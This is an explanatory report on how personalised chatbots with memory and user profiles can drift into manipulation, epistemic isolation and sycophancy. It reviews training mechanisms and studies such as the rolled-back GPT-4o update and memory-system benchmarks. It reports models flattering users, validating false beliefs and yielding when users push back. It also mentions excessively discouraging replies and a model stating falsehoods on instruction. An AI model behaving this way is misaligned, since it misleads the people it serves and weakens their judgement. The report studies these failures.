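# Manipulation and epistemic isolation risks from personalised generative AI

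## How generative AI is personalised and what can go wrong

Generative AI systems produce new text, images or sound on request. They are personalised when they adapt their answers to information they hold or infer about a user. The best known are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, each of which runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Early chatbots of this kind began every conversation with no information about the user. Current ones can carry facts, preferences and whole projects from one conversation to the next, so people don't have to keep repeating themselves. The worry is that a system with access to a person's beliefs, moods and weak points can also flatter them, steer them, or confirm something false.

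### How an answer comes to fit its user

A language model writes an answer one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next word given all the words before it, $p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$, then picks one and adds it to the text. The text a model receives before it answers is called the context. It includes the developer's instructions, anything the product has added about the user, and the conversation so far.

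*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) describes personalisation as one change to that formula, which makes the probability depend on the user as well. It becomes $p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, U_i)$, where $U_i$ is whatever information the system has about user $i$. The formula does not specify how this information reaches the model, but in practice there are four routes.

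The simplest form of personalisation happens within a single conversation. A user who says in their first message that they are a nurse may get more technical answers ten messages later, because the first message is still in the model's context. This needs no special feature, and it ends when the user opens a new chat.

Memory, the second route, is a product feature that stores facts or summaries from past conversations and adds them to later ones. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes how the feature developed in ChatGPT. Saved memories, introduced in April 2024, worked like a list of notes that the system wrote during a conversation when it received a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". A year later OpenAI added a background process that draws on many past chats without any request from the user, and in June 2026 it began moving users to a version built on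 that process. The newer version also updates its stored memories, so a planned trip is later recorded as a past one. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the sources can include past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and ChatGPT looks for relevant material only when it is likely to improve a response.

A user profile is a short description of the user included in the model's input. Users can write it themselves (ChatGPT calls this "custom instructions"), or the software can write it. Profiles have become harder to distinguish from memory, since memory systems now condense what they store into something much like a profile.

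The fourth route changes the model itself. Developers collect people's judgements of which answers are better and adjust the model's internal numbers so that it produces more answers like the preferred ones. They usually pool these judgements. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, pointed out that the pool was often tiny, with roughly 20 workers supplying 80% of one well-known dataset, so even a "general" model reflects particular people's preferences. The same technique could use one user's ratings, or those of similar users. They mainly expected personalised models to be branches of a single model, with one branch per user. ChatGPT's documented features mostly put text about the user into the context instead. OpenAI does train on personal users' chats and remembered information when a setting allows it, but it does so to improve its models for everyone.

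This difference matters for oversight because a user can in principle read and correct text, but nobody can do the same with changes to a model's internal numbers. Even with text, users get only a partial view. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory summary leaves things out, and that the list of sources under an answer may not show every factor that shaped it.

### One question, asked twice

Take an invented case. A user types a question about a headache into a chatbot, first with memory off and then with memory on.

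| Part of the context | Memory off | Memory on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | General rules on tone and safety | The same |
| Stored profile | Nothing | Takes warfarin, a blood thinner. Suffers from migraines. Finds doctors dismissive and prefers home remedies. |
| The question | "I've had a headache for three days. Should I see a doctor?" | The same |

With memory off, the model can use only the question, so its answer will probably suit an average person. It will say that most headaches pass, list some warning signs (sudden severe pain, a stiff neck, confusion) and suggest seeing a doctor if the pain continues.

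With memory on, the product's software first searches its stored entries on the user and places those that look relevant ahead of the question. The model then runs the same calculation over a longer text. Warfarin raises the risk of bleeding in the head, so that entry should make the model more likely to recommend getting medical advice the same day, which would be much better than the generic reply. The migraine entry makes the model more likely to treat the headache as another attack. That entry may also be wrong, for example if the user asked in spring about a single bad headache and the system recorded it as a lasting trait. The third entry makes a suggestion of rest and magnesium more likely, which is roughly what this user would like to hear. If that entry determines the answer, the result is sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise where the situation called for correction, qualification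 or resistance. Nobody can tell from the profile alone which entry will have the most influence. Afterwards the system may store a further entry, "has recurring headaches", and use it in the next answer.

Errors like the mistaken migraine entry also happen in practice. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied ChatGPT histories donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found passing complaints stored as ongoing conditions, such as a "persistent dry cough". They give examples but no rate, so it is unclear how often this happens.

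### How many people this reaches

ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, and OpenAI announced at the end of July that it had passed one billion active users, CTV News reported. By early December it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese DoNews item that relays Bloomberg.

Figures for memory are rougher. OpenAI writes of applying it to "hundreds of millions of users" but gives no exact count. Two audits of donated chat histories provide limited evidence. Zaman and Hoque found stored memories for 766 of their 1,057 users, about 72%. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found them for 65 of 80 users, mostly in Europe and the United States. However, participants in that study needed at least 100 conversations to take part, which would make stored memories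 more likely.

Both audits found that the system had created nearly all the entries without being asked: over 95% of 7,051 in the larger audit and 96% of 2,050 in the smaller. The researchers searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember" or "save", so a request phrased differently would count as automatic. That probably inflates the figures somewhat, but not enough to change the overall finding. Both audits measured the older saved memories, and the newer background process relies even less on requests.

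Dash and colleagues classed 52% of entries as psychological, such as those about the user's desires, beliefs or fears. Zaman and Hoque report that 41% of entries held health-related details, but most of those details were age, gender or occupation. The same automated classifier rated 82% of all entries as carrying no privacy risk. There were 135 entries about stigmatised conditions such as addiction or mental illness.

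### Choosing content and writing it

Websites personalised content long before chatbots did. A recommender system, the software behind a social media feed or a list of suggested videos, ranks items other people have made and shows each user those it predicts they will want. Dash and colleagues describe such platforms as mediating between creators and consumers, whereas a chatbot takes part in the conversation.

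A feed can only offer an argument for a peculiar belief if somebody has already made one, whereas a chatbot can write one on the spot, in the user's own vocabulary. Chatbots also draw on what people tell them in private, while feeds infer interests from clicks and likes. Dash and colleagues give the example of a memory entry recording that a named user fears failure, particularly over major career decisions.

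A chatbot can also respond to what a user says. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), mostly from Google DeepMind, argue in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that this gives generative AI a new risk profile. The system can adjust its approach after every reply, and over a long exchange it can shift a person's view in steps too small to notice. Humans review almost none of these exchanges. A misleading answer usually has only one reader, so nobody else can object to it as other viewers of a misleading video might.

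### Persuasion, manipulation and where the harm lies

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Much of it is welcome, and people pay tutors and fitness coaches for it. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which gives the person relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

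Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief. Much manipulation involves no deception, such as using a friend's guilt to get a favour. Nudging means arranging choices so that one becomes more likely, without removing any options or arguing for the one favoured. A pre-selected option is the usual example. El-Sayed and colleagues list several techniques of this sort under "alteration of choice environment", including defaults, anchoring (opening with a figure that influences later judgements) and decoys (adding a poor option to make another look better). Whether a nudge is manipulative seems to depend on how it works. A default is probably manipulative if it succeeds only because the user never thinks about it, but probably not if the chatbot openly points it out.

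These definitions differ on whether manipulation must be intentional. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a common philosophical account in which manipulation is intentional and covert, but they define an output as manipulative if it is likely to change the user's mind by the means described, regardless of intent. This is sensible for chatbots, since otherwise no case could be decided without first settling whether a language model can intend anything.

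El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Outcome harm comes from what the person ends up believing or doing. Even honest argument can cause it, as when a chatbot gives good reasons for a healthier diet and the user goes on to develop an eating disorder. Process harm is the damage manipulation does to a person's autonomy or thinking, even if the result is harmless. Rational persuasion does not cause process harm. One practical reason to watch the process is that outcomes depend so much on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user but endanger another who is already underweight. However, real conversations mix rational and manipulative persuasion, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to sustain there.

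They list personalisation as one of six mechanisms of persuasion, along with trust and rapport, anthropomorphism (the attribution of human traits to a machine), deception, manipulative strategies such as threats or fearmongering, and changes to the choice environment. They judge that personalisation does little process harm by itself. For example, giving someone with a history of burnout reasons to take a break is tailored persuasion, but it is entirely rational. However, personalisation can make the other mechanisms more effective, since a system with a record of a user's anxiety can target its appeals to fear more precisely.

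### Bubbles, echo chambers and isolation

People can also reach wrong conclusions because information never reaches them or because they have learned to dismiss it. Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes these two cases and defines an epistemic bubble as a social structure with "inadequate coverage through a process of exclusion by omission". Other views are missing, often by accident. For example, someone who gets their news from friends they chose for their company may live in a bubble that nobody planned.

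In an echo chamber the other views are audible and their sources are distrusted. Nguyen's definition has several parts. An echo chamber is a community with a large gap in trust between members and outsiders; it discredits the outsiders and inflates the standing of insiders; and membership requires a set of core beliefs, some of which justify that very gap. Outside criticism then arrives already discounted. This is why the remedies differ. Showing people what they have missed can burst a bubble, while the same evidence may strengthen an echo chamber. Nguyen compares the second case to the way cults, on the traditional account, teach recruits to distrust everyone outside. (Some scholars of religion reject that account of cults.)

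Bubbles can also make people overconfident. Agreement from others is normally a good reason for more confidence, but only if it adds new evidence. Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's example of a reader who goes through a stack of identical newspapers and treats each copy as fresh confirmation of the headline. A chatbot whose answers draw on a user's stored opinions can mislead the user in the same way, because its agreement seems like a second opinion but is partly the user's own opinion repeated.

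Nguyen was writing about groups, so the terms need some stretching to fit one person with a chatbot. A chatbot can leave out other views, as a bubble does, or cast doubt on a user's doctor or family, as an echo chamber does. It can also take up the time in which the user would have asked somebody else. Any of these may produce epistemic isolation, in which a person is cut off from the information and people that could correct their beliefs. Epistemic isolation comes in degrees, and the practical test is whether a correction would reach the person and whether they would give it a fair hearing.

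### What personalisation is good for

Personalisation has substantial benefits, and some are available now. In OpenAI's own demonstration, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash with an underwater camera. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a long checklist and leaves the user to work out what is compatible, whereas with memory it names a part that fits the user's camera housing and flash.

Kirk and colleagues' taxonomy sets benefits to individuals against risks, and many of the risks are the same property seen from the other side.

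| Benefit | Risk set against it |
|---|---|
| Efficiency: fewer prompts to get a task done | Effort: users do unpaid work by giving feedback |
| Usefulness: answers that fit the user's needs and knowledge | Dependency: over-reliance and compulsive use |
| Respect for values: room for different beliefs and cultures | Bias reinforcement: existing leanings grow stronger |
| Autonomy: more control over how the model behaves | Profiling: assumptions about people from their group or location |
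| Empathy and companionship | Anthropomorphism: unhealthy attachment and over-disclosure |

Loss of privacy is a risk with no matching benefit. For society, the expected benefits are better service for people who speak neglected dialects or have disabilities, less dominance by one culture's defaults, wider participation in shaping models, and higher productivity. The corresponding concerns are unequal access, polarisation, malicious use, lost jobs and environmental harm. The argument about cultural defaults deserves particular weight because an unpersonalised model is not neutral. When asked what a wedding looks like, one early system favoured Western customs.

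The taxonomy dates from the first months of ChatGPT's memory feature. It lists possibilities without ranking them by likelihood or severity. It includes a caution that applies to both columns: fitting a model to a user's preferences, especially inferred ones, does not guarantee results that the user would endorse on reflection.

Three of the possible harms concern what people believe and how they come to believe it. The first is manipulation, where a system influences the user by bypassing their reasoning. The second is epistemic isolation. The third is reinforced false belief, where a system repeats a user's mistaken idea with apparent support and the user becomes more confident in it. At the extreme, the user may move towards a delusion, a fixed false belief that persists despite contrary evidence. These harms can occur separately. For example, a chatbot that agrees too easily can entrench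 an error in someone who is not isolated, though having many friends and a good doctor gives that person more chances to hear that they are wrong.

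## Why models agree with their users, and what memory adds

In the headache example, a stored preference for home remedies could tilt the answer towards what the user wanted to hear. But chatbots agreed with people too readily before they had any memory, so stored profiles can't be the whole explanation. Researchers have looked for the cause in the human ratings that developers train on, in automated judges that also rate answers, in training for a warm manner, and in the text a model reads just before it answers. The best-known explanation is that people rate flattering answers highly, so models learn to flatter. It has some support, but recent evidence suggests it is incomplete.

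### When agreement is a fault

Tests of sycophancy often count all agreement with the user, which penalises a model for agreeing with people who are right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, counts agreement only where the model should have objected.

Their grader is itself a language model. It uses a label for the user's claim (valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of values, or impossible to verify) and rates the reply on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It flags a reply only if the claim needed challenging and the model didn't challenge it, so it doesn't treat a religious belief as a factual error or penalise a model for agreeing with a user who is right. The grader matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 examples and an expert panel on 93% of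 another 99. An error rate of 7 or 8% is larger than some of the effects the team measured, though errors that affect both sides of a comparison equally wouldn't create a difference.

### How feedback turns into behaviour

OpenAI describes its training process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Developers start with a model that has only learned to predict text and train it to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

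In the classic version, the scores come from human choices. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to give every answer a number $r$, such that the difference between two numbers predicts the choice:

$$P(\text{rater prefers } a \text{ to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

The reward model learns only from raters' choices, not their reasons. If raters slightly more often pick the answer that sides with the user, the model learns to give such answers a little extra reward. It may then do so even when the user is wrong.

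ChatGPT's training combines many signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on the relative weight of each signal. Adding a signal that isn't bad in itself can therefore do harm if it weakens the influence of a useful one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By OpenAI's account, something like this happened in April 2025. The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. Staff changed its standing instructions that night to limit the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI writes that, besides complimenting users, the model was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

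The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had already blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

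OpenAI released the model despite this problem because the usual measurements looked good. The model did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users in a trial seemed to like it, though a trial that measures whether users like the answers is poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, so the company had only their impression to weigh against the positive results. It has since promised to let behavioural problems block a release, even when the metrics look good.

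OpenAI published no figures that separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes, so the episode is only suggestive evidence about human feedback. The company said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase.

### What people's ratings reward

If people generally prefer flattery, that should show in the datasets of human choices that developers train on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three of these datasets, grading whether the answer people preferred in each pair was more or less agreeable than the other. They defined the gap as the difference between the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and the share in which it was less agreeable.

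| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (from Anthropic) | Crowdworkers acting as the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users voting on an open website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

These preferences are weak. Ties were the most common outcome in every dataset. In Community Alignment, where people chose among four answers, they picked the single most agreeable one only 5.3% of the time. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues' summary, an earlier study by Cheng and colleagues also found a small lean towards sycophantic answers in four datasets.

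Where the preference for agreement appears matters more than its size. For valid factual claims, where agreement is the right response, the gaps in favour of agreement were 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. A good part of the apparent preference for flattery is therefore a preference for correct answers. A model trained on such data might still learn to agree even when the user is wrong.

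The one large exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about morality or their dealings with other people. The gap was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred being corrected. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the task explains the difference, because Arena voters may simply choose the answer they personally like, whereas Community Alignment annotators may judge with values more explicitly in mind. This would fit OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings, which also come from the person who asked the question.

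People therefore seem to reward unwarranted support on personal and moral matters when they rate answers for themselves, but not in general. It is still unclear how much this contributes to the behaviour of finished models, because the Meta team examined the ratings but didn't train any model on them.

### Judges that reward support

Developers can also have a language model score answers against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. A rubric can reward flattery even if nobody asked for it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for pleasant-sounding values without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric still rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

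They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, against 20 such values. Each value had two rubrics, one that emphasised it and one that favoured its opposite. For every prompt, the model wrote a group of answers, the judge gave each a score $r_i$, and the software turned that score into a push up or down:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's average score and spread, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by the spread lets small differences in score have a large effect. If a judge gives four answers the scores 7, 7, 7 and 8, training reinforces the last one practically as strongly as if the other three had scored 1. A judge that consistently scores agreement slightly higher can therefore keep moving the model toward agreement.

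After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases, compared with 36.93% for models trained the opposite way. The gap was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The overall gap grew throughout training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000, with no sign of levelling off. However, models trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately in 37.89% of cases, so emphasising the values added only about two points.

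Bhattacharjee and colleagues had also deliberately searched for values likely to cause trouble. When they picked 20 values at random, some raised sycophancy and others lowered it. The experiment shows that the mechanism works in one small model, and they say it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is in real products.

### Training for warmth

Companies also train chatbots to sound friendly, assuming that tone can change without affecting content. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this assumption on five models, including GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took real conversations with chatbots, had the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer style with the aim of keeping the content the same, and trained the models on the rewritten conversations. They expected the models to become less accurate because people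 who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting others, and models learn from text that people wrote.

The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, and the abstract's "+10 to +30" describes the high end. When the user also stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the original models'. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

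The gap between warm and original models was especially large, at 11.9 points, on questions that included an expression of sadness. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. Admiration for the model narrowed the gap to 5.24 points, which would be surprising if the models were simply responding to friendliness.

Several checks suggest that warmth itself is responsible. The warm models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect to 6.99 points. In the most useful check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Ibrahim and colleagues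 acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways too, so this check doesn't isolate warmth perfectly.

The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) also describes a test of two models that received written instructions to be warm but no extra training. The effect was smaller and less consistent than with training, but errors still rose by as much as 14 points in one model and 12 in the other when users stated false beliefs. Users can write similar instructions through features such as ChatGPT's custom instructions, so a person could make their chatbot less accurate just by asking it to be kinder. All five models in the study are from 2024, and newer ones may be better at combining warmth with accuracy.

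### A profile just before the question

The habits described so far come from a model's training and affect every user. To test the added effect of information about a particular user, Bhattacharjee and colleagues built SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages designed to draw inappropriate agreement. They wrote each message for one of 953 invented people and gave it to 14 models with and without various kinds of personal context.

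A one-paragraph profile of the right person, placed directly before the question, raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The average increase was almost identical for medium-stakes and high-stakes questions.

A profile of the wrong person changed little, so the mere presence of a profile isn't the cause. Length isn't the cause either, since a long conversation about mathematics, science and coding (32,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that models process) lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points. A long conversation with personal content raised it by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when it came from a different invented person, which is harder to explain. The right profile had less influence when a long conversation separated it from the question. With the technical conversation in between,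 agreement was 2.42 points above the level with no context.

The test makes an effect easier to find because each message targeted the person in the profile, so the profile was always relevant. Real memories are less complete, and many are irrelevant to the question. The 6.97 points measure how sensitive models are to a profile, not how often ChatGPT or Claude flatters its actual users.

### Two weeks of real conversations

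Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real people instead. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges asked the study's chatbot whatever they would normally ask one, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models these conversations, or short memory profiles that a model had distilled from them, and looked for two kinds of sycophancy.

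Agreement sycophancy is the familiar kind, where the model is too agreeable or flattering. The test for it used ten disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", rewritten as questions a student might ask. In each, the forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint at all that the user had done anything wrong. Even by this generous standard, the rates with no context ran from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT 4.1 Mini.

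The table shows how much each kind of context changed these rates. The changes can be read as percentage points because they come from a regression on a yes-or-no outcome.

| Model | Rate with no context | Change with real conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
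| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

These increases are much larger than the ones in Meta's test. Part of the reason may be that the memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. The models' accuracy about a user's personality made no significant difference. Three models became 5 to 15 points more agreeable after reading conversations that contained nothing about the user, whereas Meta found that unrelated technical conversation slightly reduces inappropriate agreement. The two studies used different filler text, models and tasks, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflict. The Llama results are also less reliable, because long contexts often made that model produce gibberish and the researchers discarded those cases.

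Perspective sycophancy is a subtler form, in which a model explains something from the user's point of view without necessarily agreeing with any claim. Jain and colleagues had two models explain policies on ten American political topics, with and without access to a student's conversations, and asked the students to rate on a four-point scale how closely each explanation reflected their own views. Access to the conversations alone made no significant difference. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, the student rated its explanations about a quarter to half a point closer to their own views than when it had inferred nothing. Students judged GPT 4.1 Mini's description of their politics at least somewhat accurate 71% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4's 45% of the time.

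Agreement and slanted explanations seem to have different triggers. Almost any context can increase agreement, but a model can slant an explanation to suit the user only if it has information about the user's perspective. It is also harder to say when adopting that perspective becomes a fault, because an explanation can fit it and still be accurate.

### What memory systems leave out

Unlike those two studies, *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial memory products. The researchers, who work at the AI company Writer, used a benchmark called MIST to test Mem0, MemOS and Zep, three systems that developers can add to a chatbot.

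The team started from 598 questions in science, medicine and morality that have an accepted answer. For each they generated a conversation in which a simulated user expresses a plausible misconception. They then put the question to a model in a new exchange, giving it either the full earlier conversation or only what the memory system had stored. Their measure looks only at questions the model gets right when it has no context:

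$$\text{sycophancy} = P(y_i = y_i^{*} \mid y_i^{0} = \hat{y}_i)$$

Here $y_i^{0}$ is the model's answer without context, $\hat{y}_i$ is the correct answer, $y_i$ is the answer with context, and $y_i^{*}$ is the wrong answer implied by the user's misconception. The measure is the share of initially correct answers that change to the user's error when context is added.

The memory systems made models flip far more often on moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flipped 1.6% of the time after reading the full conversation and 40.2% of the time when it relied on Mem0. For GPT-5.2 the rate rose from 5.7% to 41.2%, even though the closely related GPT 5.1 had shown no significant change in the study by Jain and colleagues. A low rate without memory therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate with it. The effect was far smaller on scientific and medical questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to 3.5%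 with Mem0. Models may treat a stored moral opinion as the standard the user wants them to apply, which would make moral questions especially vulnerable, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Bensal and colleagues trace most of the problem to extraction, the step in which the system selects snippets to store. If a user states a misconception and the chatbot corrects it, the system may store the misconception without the correction. Mem0's results fit this explanation well. Its rate on moral questions was almost the same whether the chatbot in the earlier conversation had supported the user's error (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%), but fell to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake after being criticised. Zep seems to keep more of what the chatbot says, and its rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% under criticism alone.

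Memory can also pass on correct beliefs, and stored beliefs strongly influence a model's answers whether or not they are true. When the simulated user had been right, stored memories led models to correct up to 87% of their wrong answers on moral questions and about 40% on scientific ones. The figure for moral questions was 72% when models had the full conversation and no memory system.

The researchers tried three repairs on Mem0 and checked each against a separate test of how well the system recalls facts.

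| Version of Mem0 | Flips on moral questions | Flips on science and medicine | Score on recall test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be mere opinions | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Chatbot's own replies included in extraction | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Summary of the whole conversation instead of snippets | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

Summaries worked best and didn't reduce recall, which suggests that memory needn't make a model this sycophantic. But their rate of 12.8% was still about twice the rate with the full conversation, and the summaries couldn't update old information, so they would probably get worse as a user's history grew. When the chatbot's replies were included, the system often recorded the correction as if the user had said it, leaving one entry with two opposing views. The team didn't try the repairs on MemOS or Zep.

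All the conversations were synthetic, and ChatGPT's memory works differently from these add-on systems. Still, in nearly every comparison across the studies by Meta, Jain and Bensal, a short note about the user increased sycophancy more than the conversations themselves did (Llama 4 Scout is the exception). Lost corrections explain this for MIST, but not for Meta's study, where the profiles described invented people. There, the position of the profile right before the question probably matters more. Either way, the condensed profiles now common in chatbots look riskier than letting a model reread old chats.

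### How newer models score

When given no user profile, the 14 models in Meta's test agreed inappropriately at rates ranging from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models near the low end. Most of the available evidence on the latest models comes from the companies that make them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes an automated audit with about 4,100 sessions per model. In these sessions, one AI system probes the model in simulated situations and another scores its behaviour on several dozen qualities. Many situations have nothing to do with a given quality, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. The audit tool Petri, which Anthropic also uses, gives scores from 1 to 10 that combine how often a fault occurs with how severe it is, so a score of 2 doesn't mean that a model flatters people 2% or 20% of the time.

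Progress on these measures has been uneven. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same on sycophancy as earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, according to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). Anthropic's expert testers nonetheless found it prone to agreeing when users pushed back. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, meaning excessively discouraging ones. This is a real drawback, since people with good ideas should hear that they are good. The September model was "less honest under pressure" than recent Claude models when deployers instructed it to state low-harm falsehoods. This differs from giving in to a user, but it shows that honesty can decline from one release to the next.

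Outside researchers are more pessimistic. According to Губайловский's Russian news article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Stanford team found that nearly half of the weaknesses researchers had reported in language models disappeared within about 16 months on average, but sycophancy was one of three that grew. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports that in November 2026, UNESCO and University College London found that popular models quickly abandon established climate science when users object.

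These findings may be consistent with the companies' reports. Anthropic compares its own successive models in its own simulations, while the Stanford team studied models from across the industry. A model that has stopped offering unprompted praise may also still give way when a user insists. The testers' complaint about Opus 4.7 and the climate study both suggest that models yield when users push back, which makes this the best-supported weakness of recent models.

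## Whether knowing the user makes persuasion stronger

A short note about a user makes many models more agreeable, but researchers disagree about whether it also helps a model change that user's mind. Some hold that a message tailored to a person's traits persuades clearly better than a general one. Others think that tailoring adds little and that chatbots persuade mostly by supplying a lot of relevant facts. Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compared. A tailored message can do well against a badly tailored one, or against a human opponent, and still be hardly more persuasive than a good message written for everyone.

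### Advertisements matched to personality

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 and ChatGPT write short advertisements and appeals for people with a particular trait. One prompt asked for an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic", and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants marked on an 11-point scale which of the two worked better on them, then filled in a standard personality questionnaire. If matching an ad to someone's personality makes it more persuasive, extraverts should lean towards the first ad.

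In the first study, with 120 people, those who scored higher on extraversion more strongly preferred the ad tailored to extraverts. Each standard deviation of extraversion went with a preference 0.40 standard deviations stronger (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.63, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well). Openness and conscientiousness had similar effects, but agreeableness had no significant effect. When 471 people took the same test, the three effects shrank to between 0.16 and 0.29. Telling some of these participants beforehand that an AI had tailored the ads to different personalities made no significant difference.

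The results for money were less consistent than those for opinions of the ads. In one study, where each participant saw several phone ads, people one standard deviation higher in extraversion said they would pay $33 more for the phone in the extravert ad. In another, people one standard deviation more liberal would donate about $2 more, out of a possible $100, to politicians whose climate speeches appealed to liberal rather than conservative values. In a stricter study, each participant saw only one phone ad and one speech about climate policy. People whose personality or politics matched the message still rated it as more effective, by 0.25 for the phone ad (0.03 to 0.47) and 0.23 for the speech (0.02 to 0.43). But the effects on what they would pay or donate were only 0.04 and 0.08, and neither was significant.

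Most of these studies compared matched messages with mismatched ones. Only the last, with 297 people, used generic ads as the comparison, and Matz and colleagues count it as further support. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) took a similar approach in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, where 440 and then 804 people rated ten real political ads from Facebook. People found an ad more persuasive the more closely its style matched their own level of openness.

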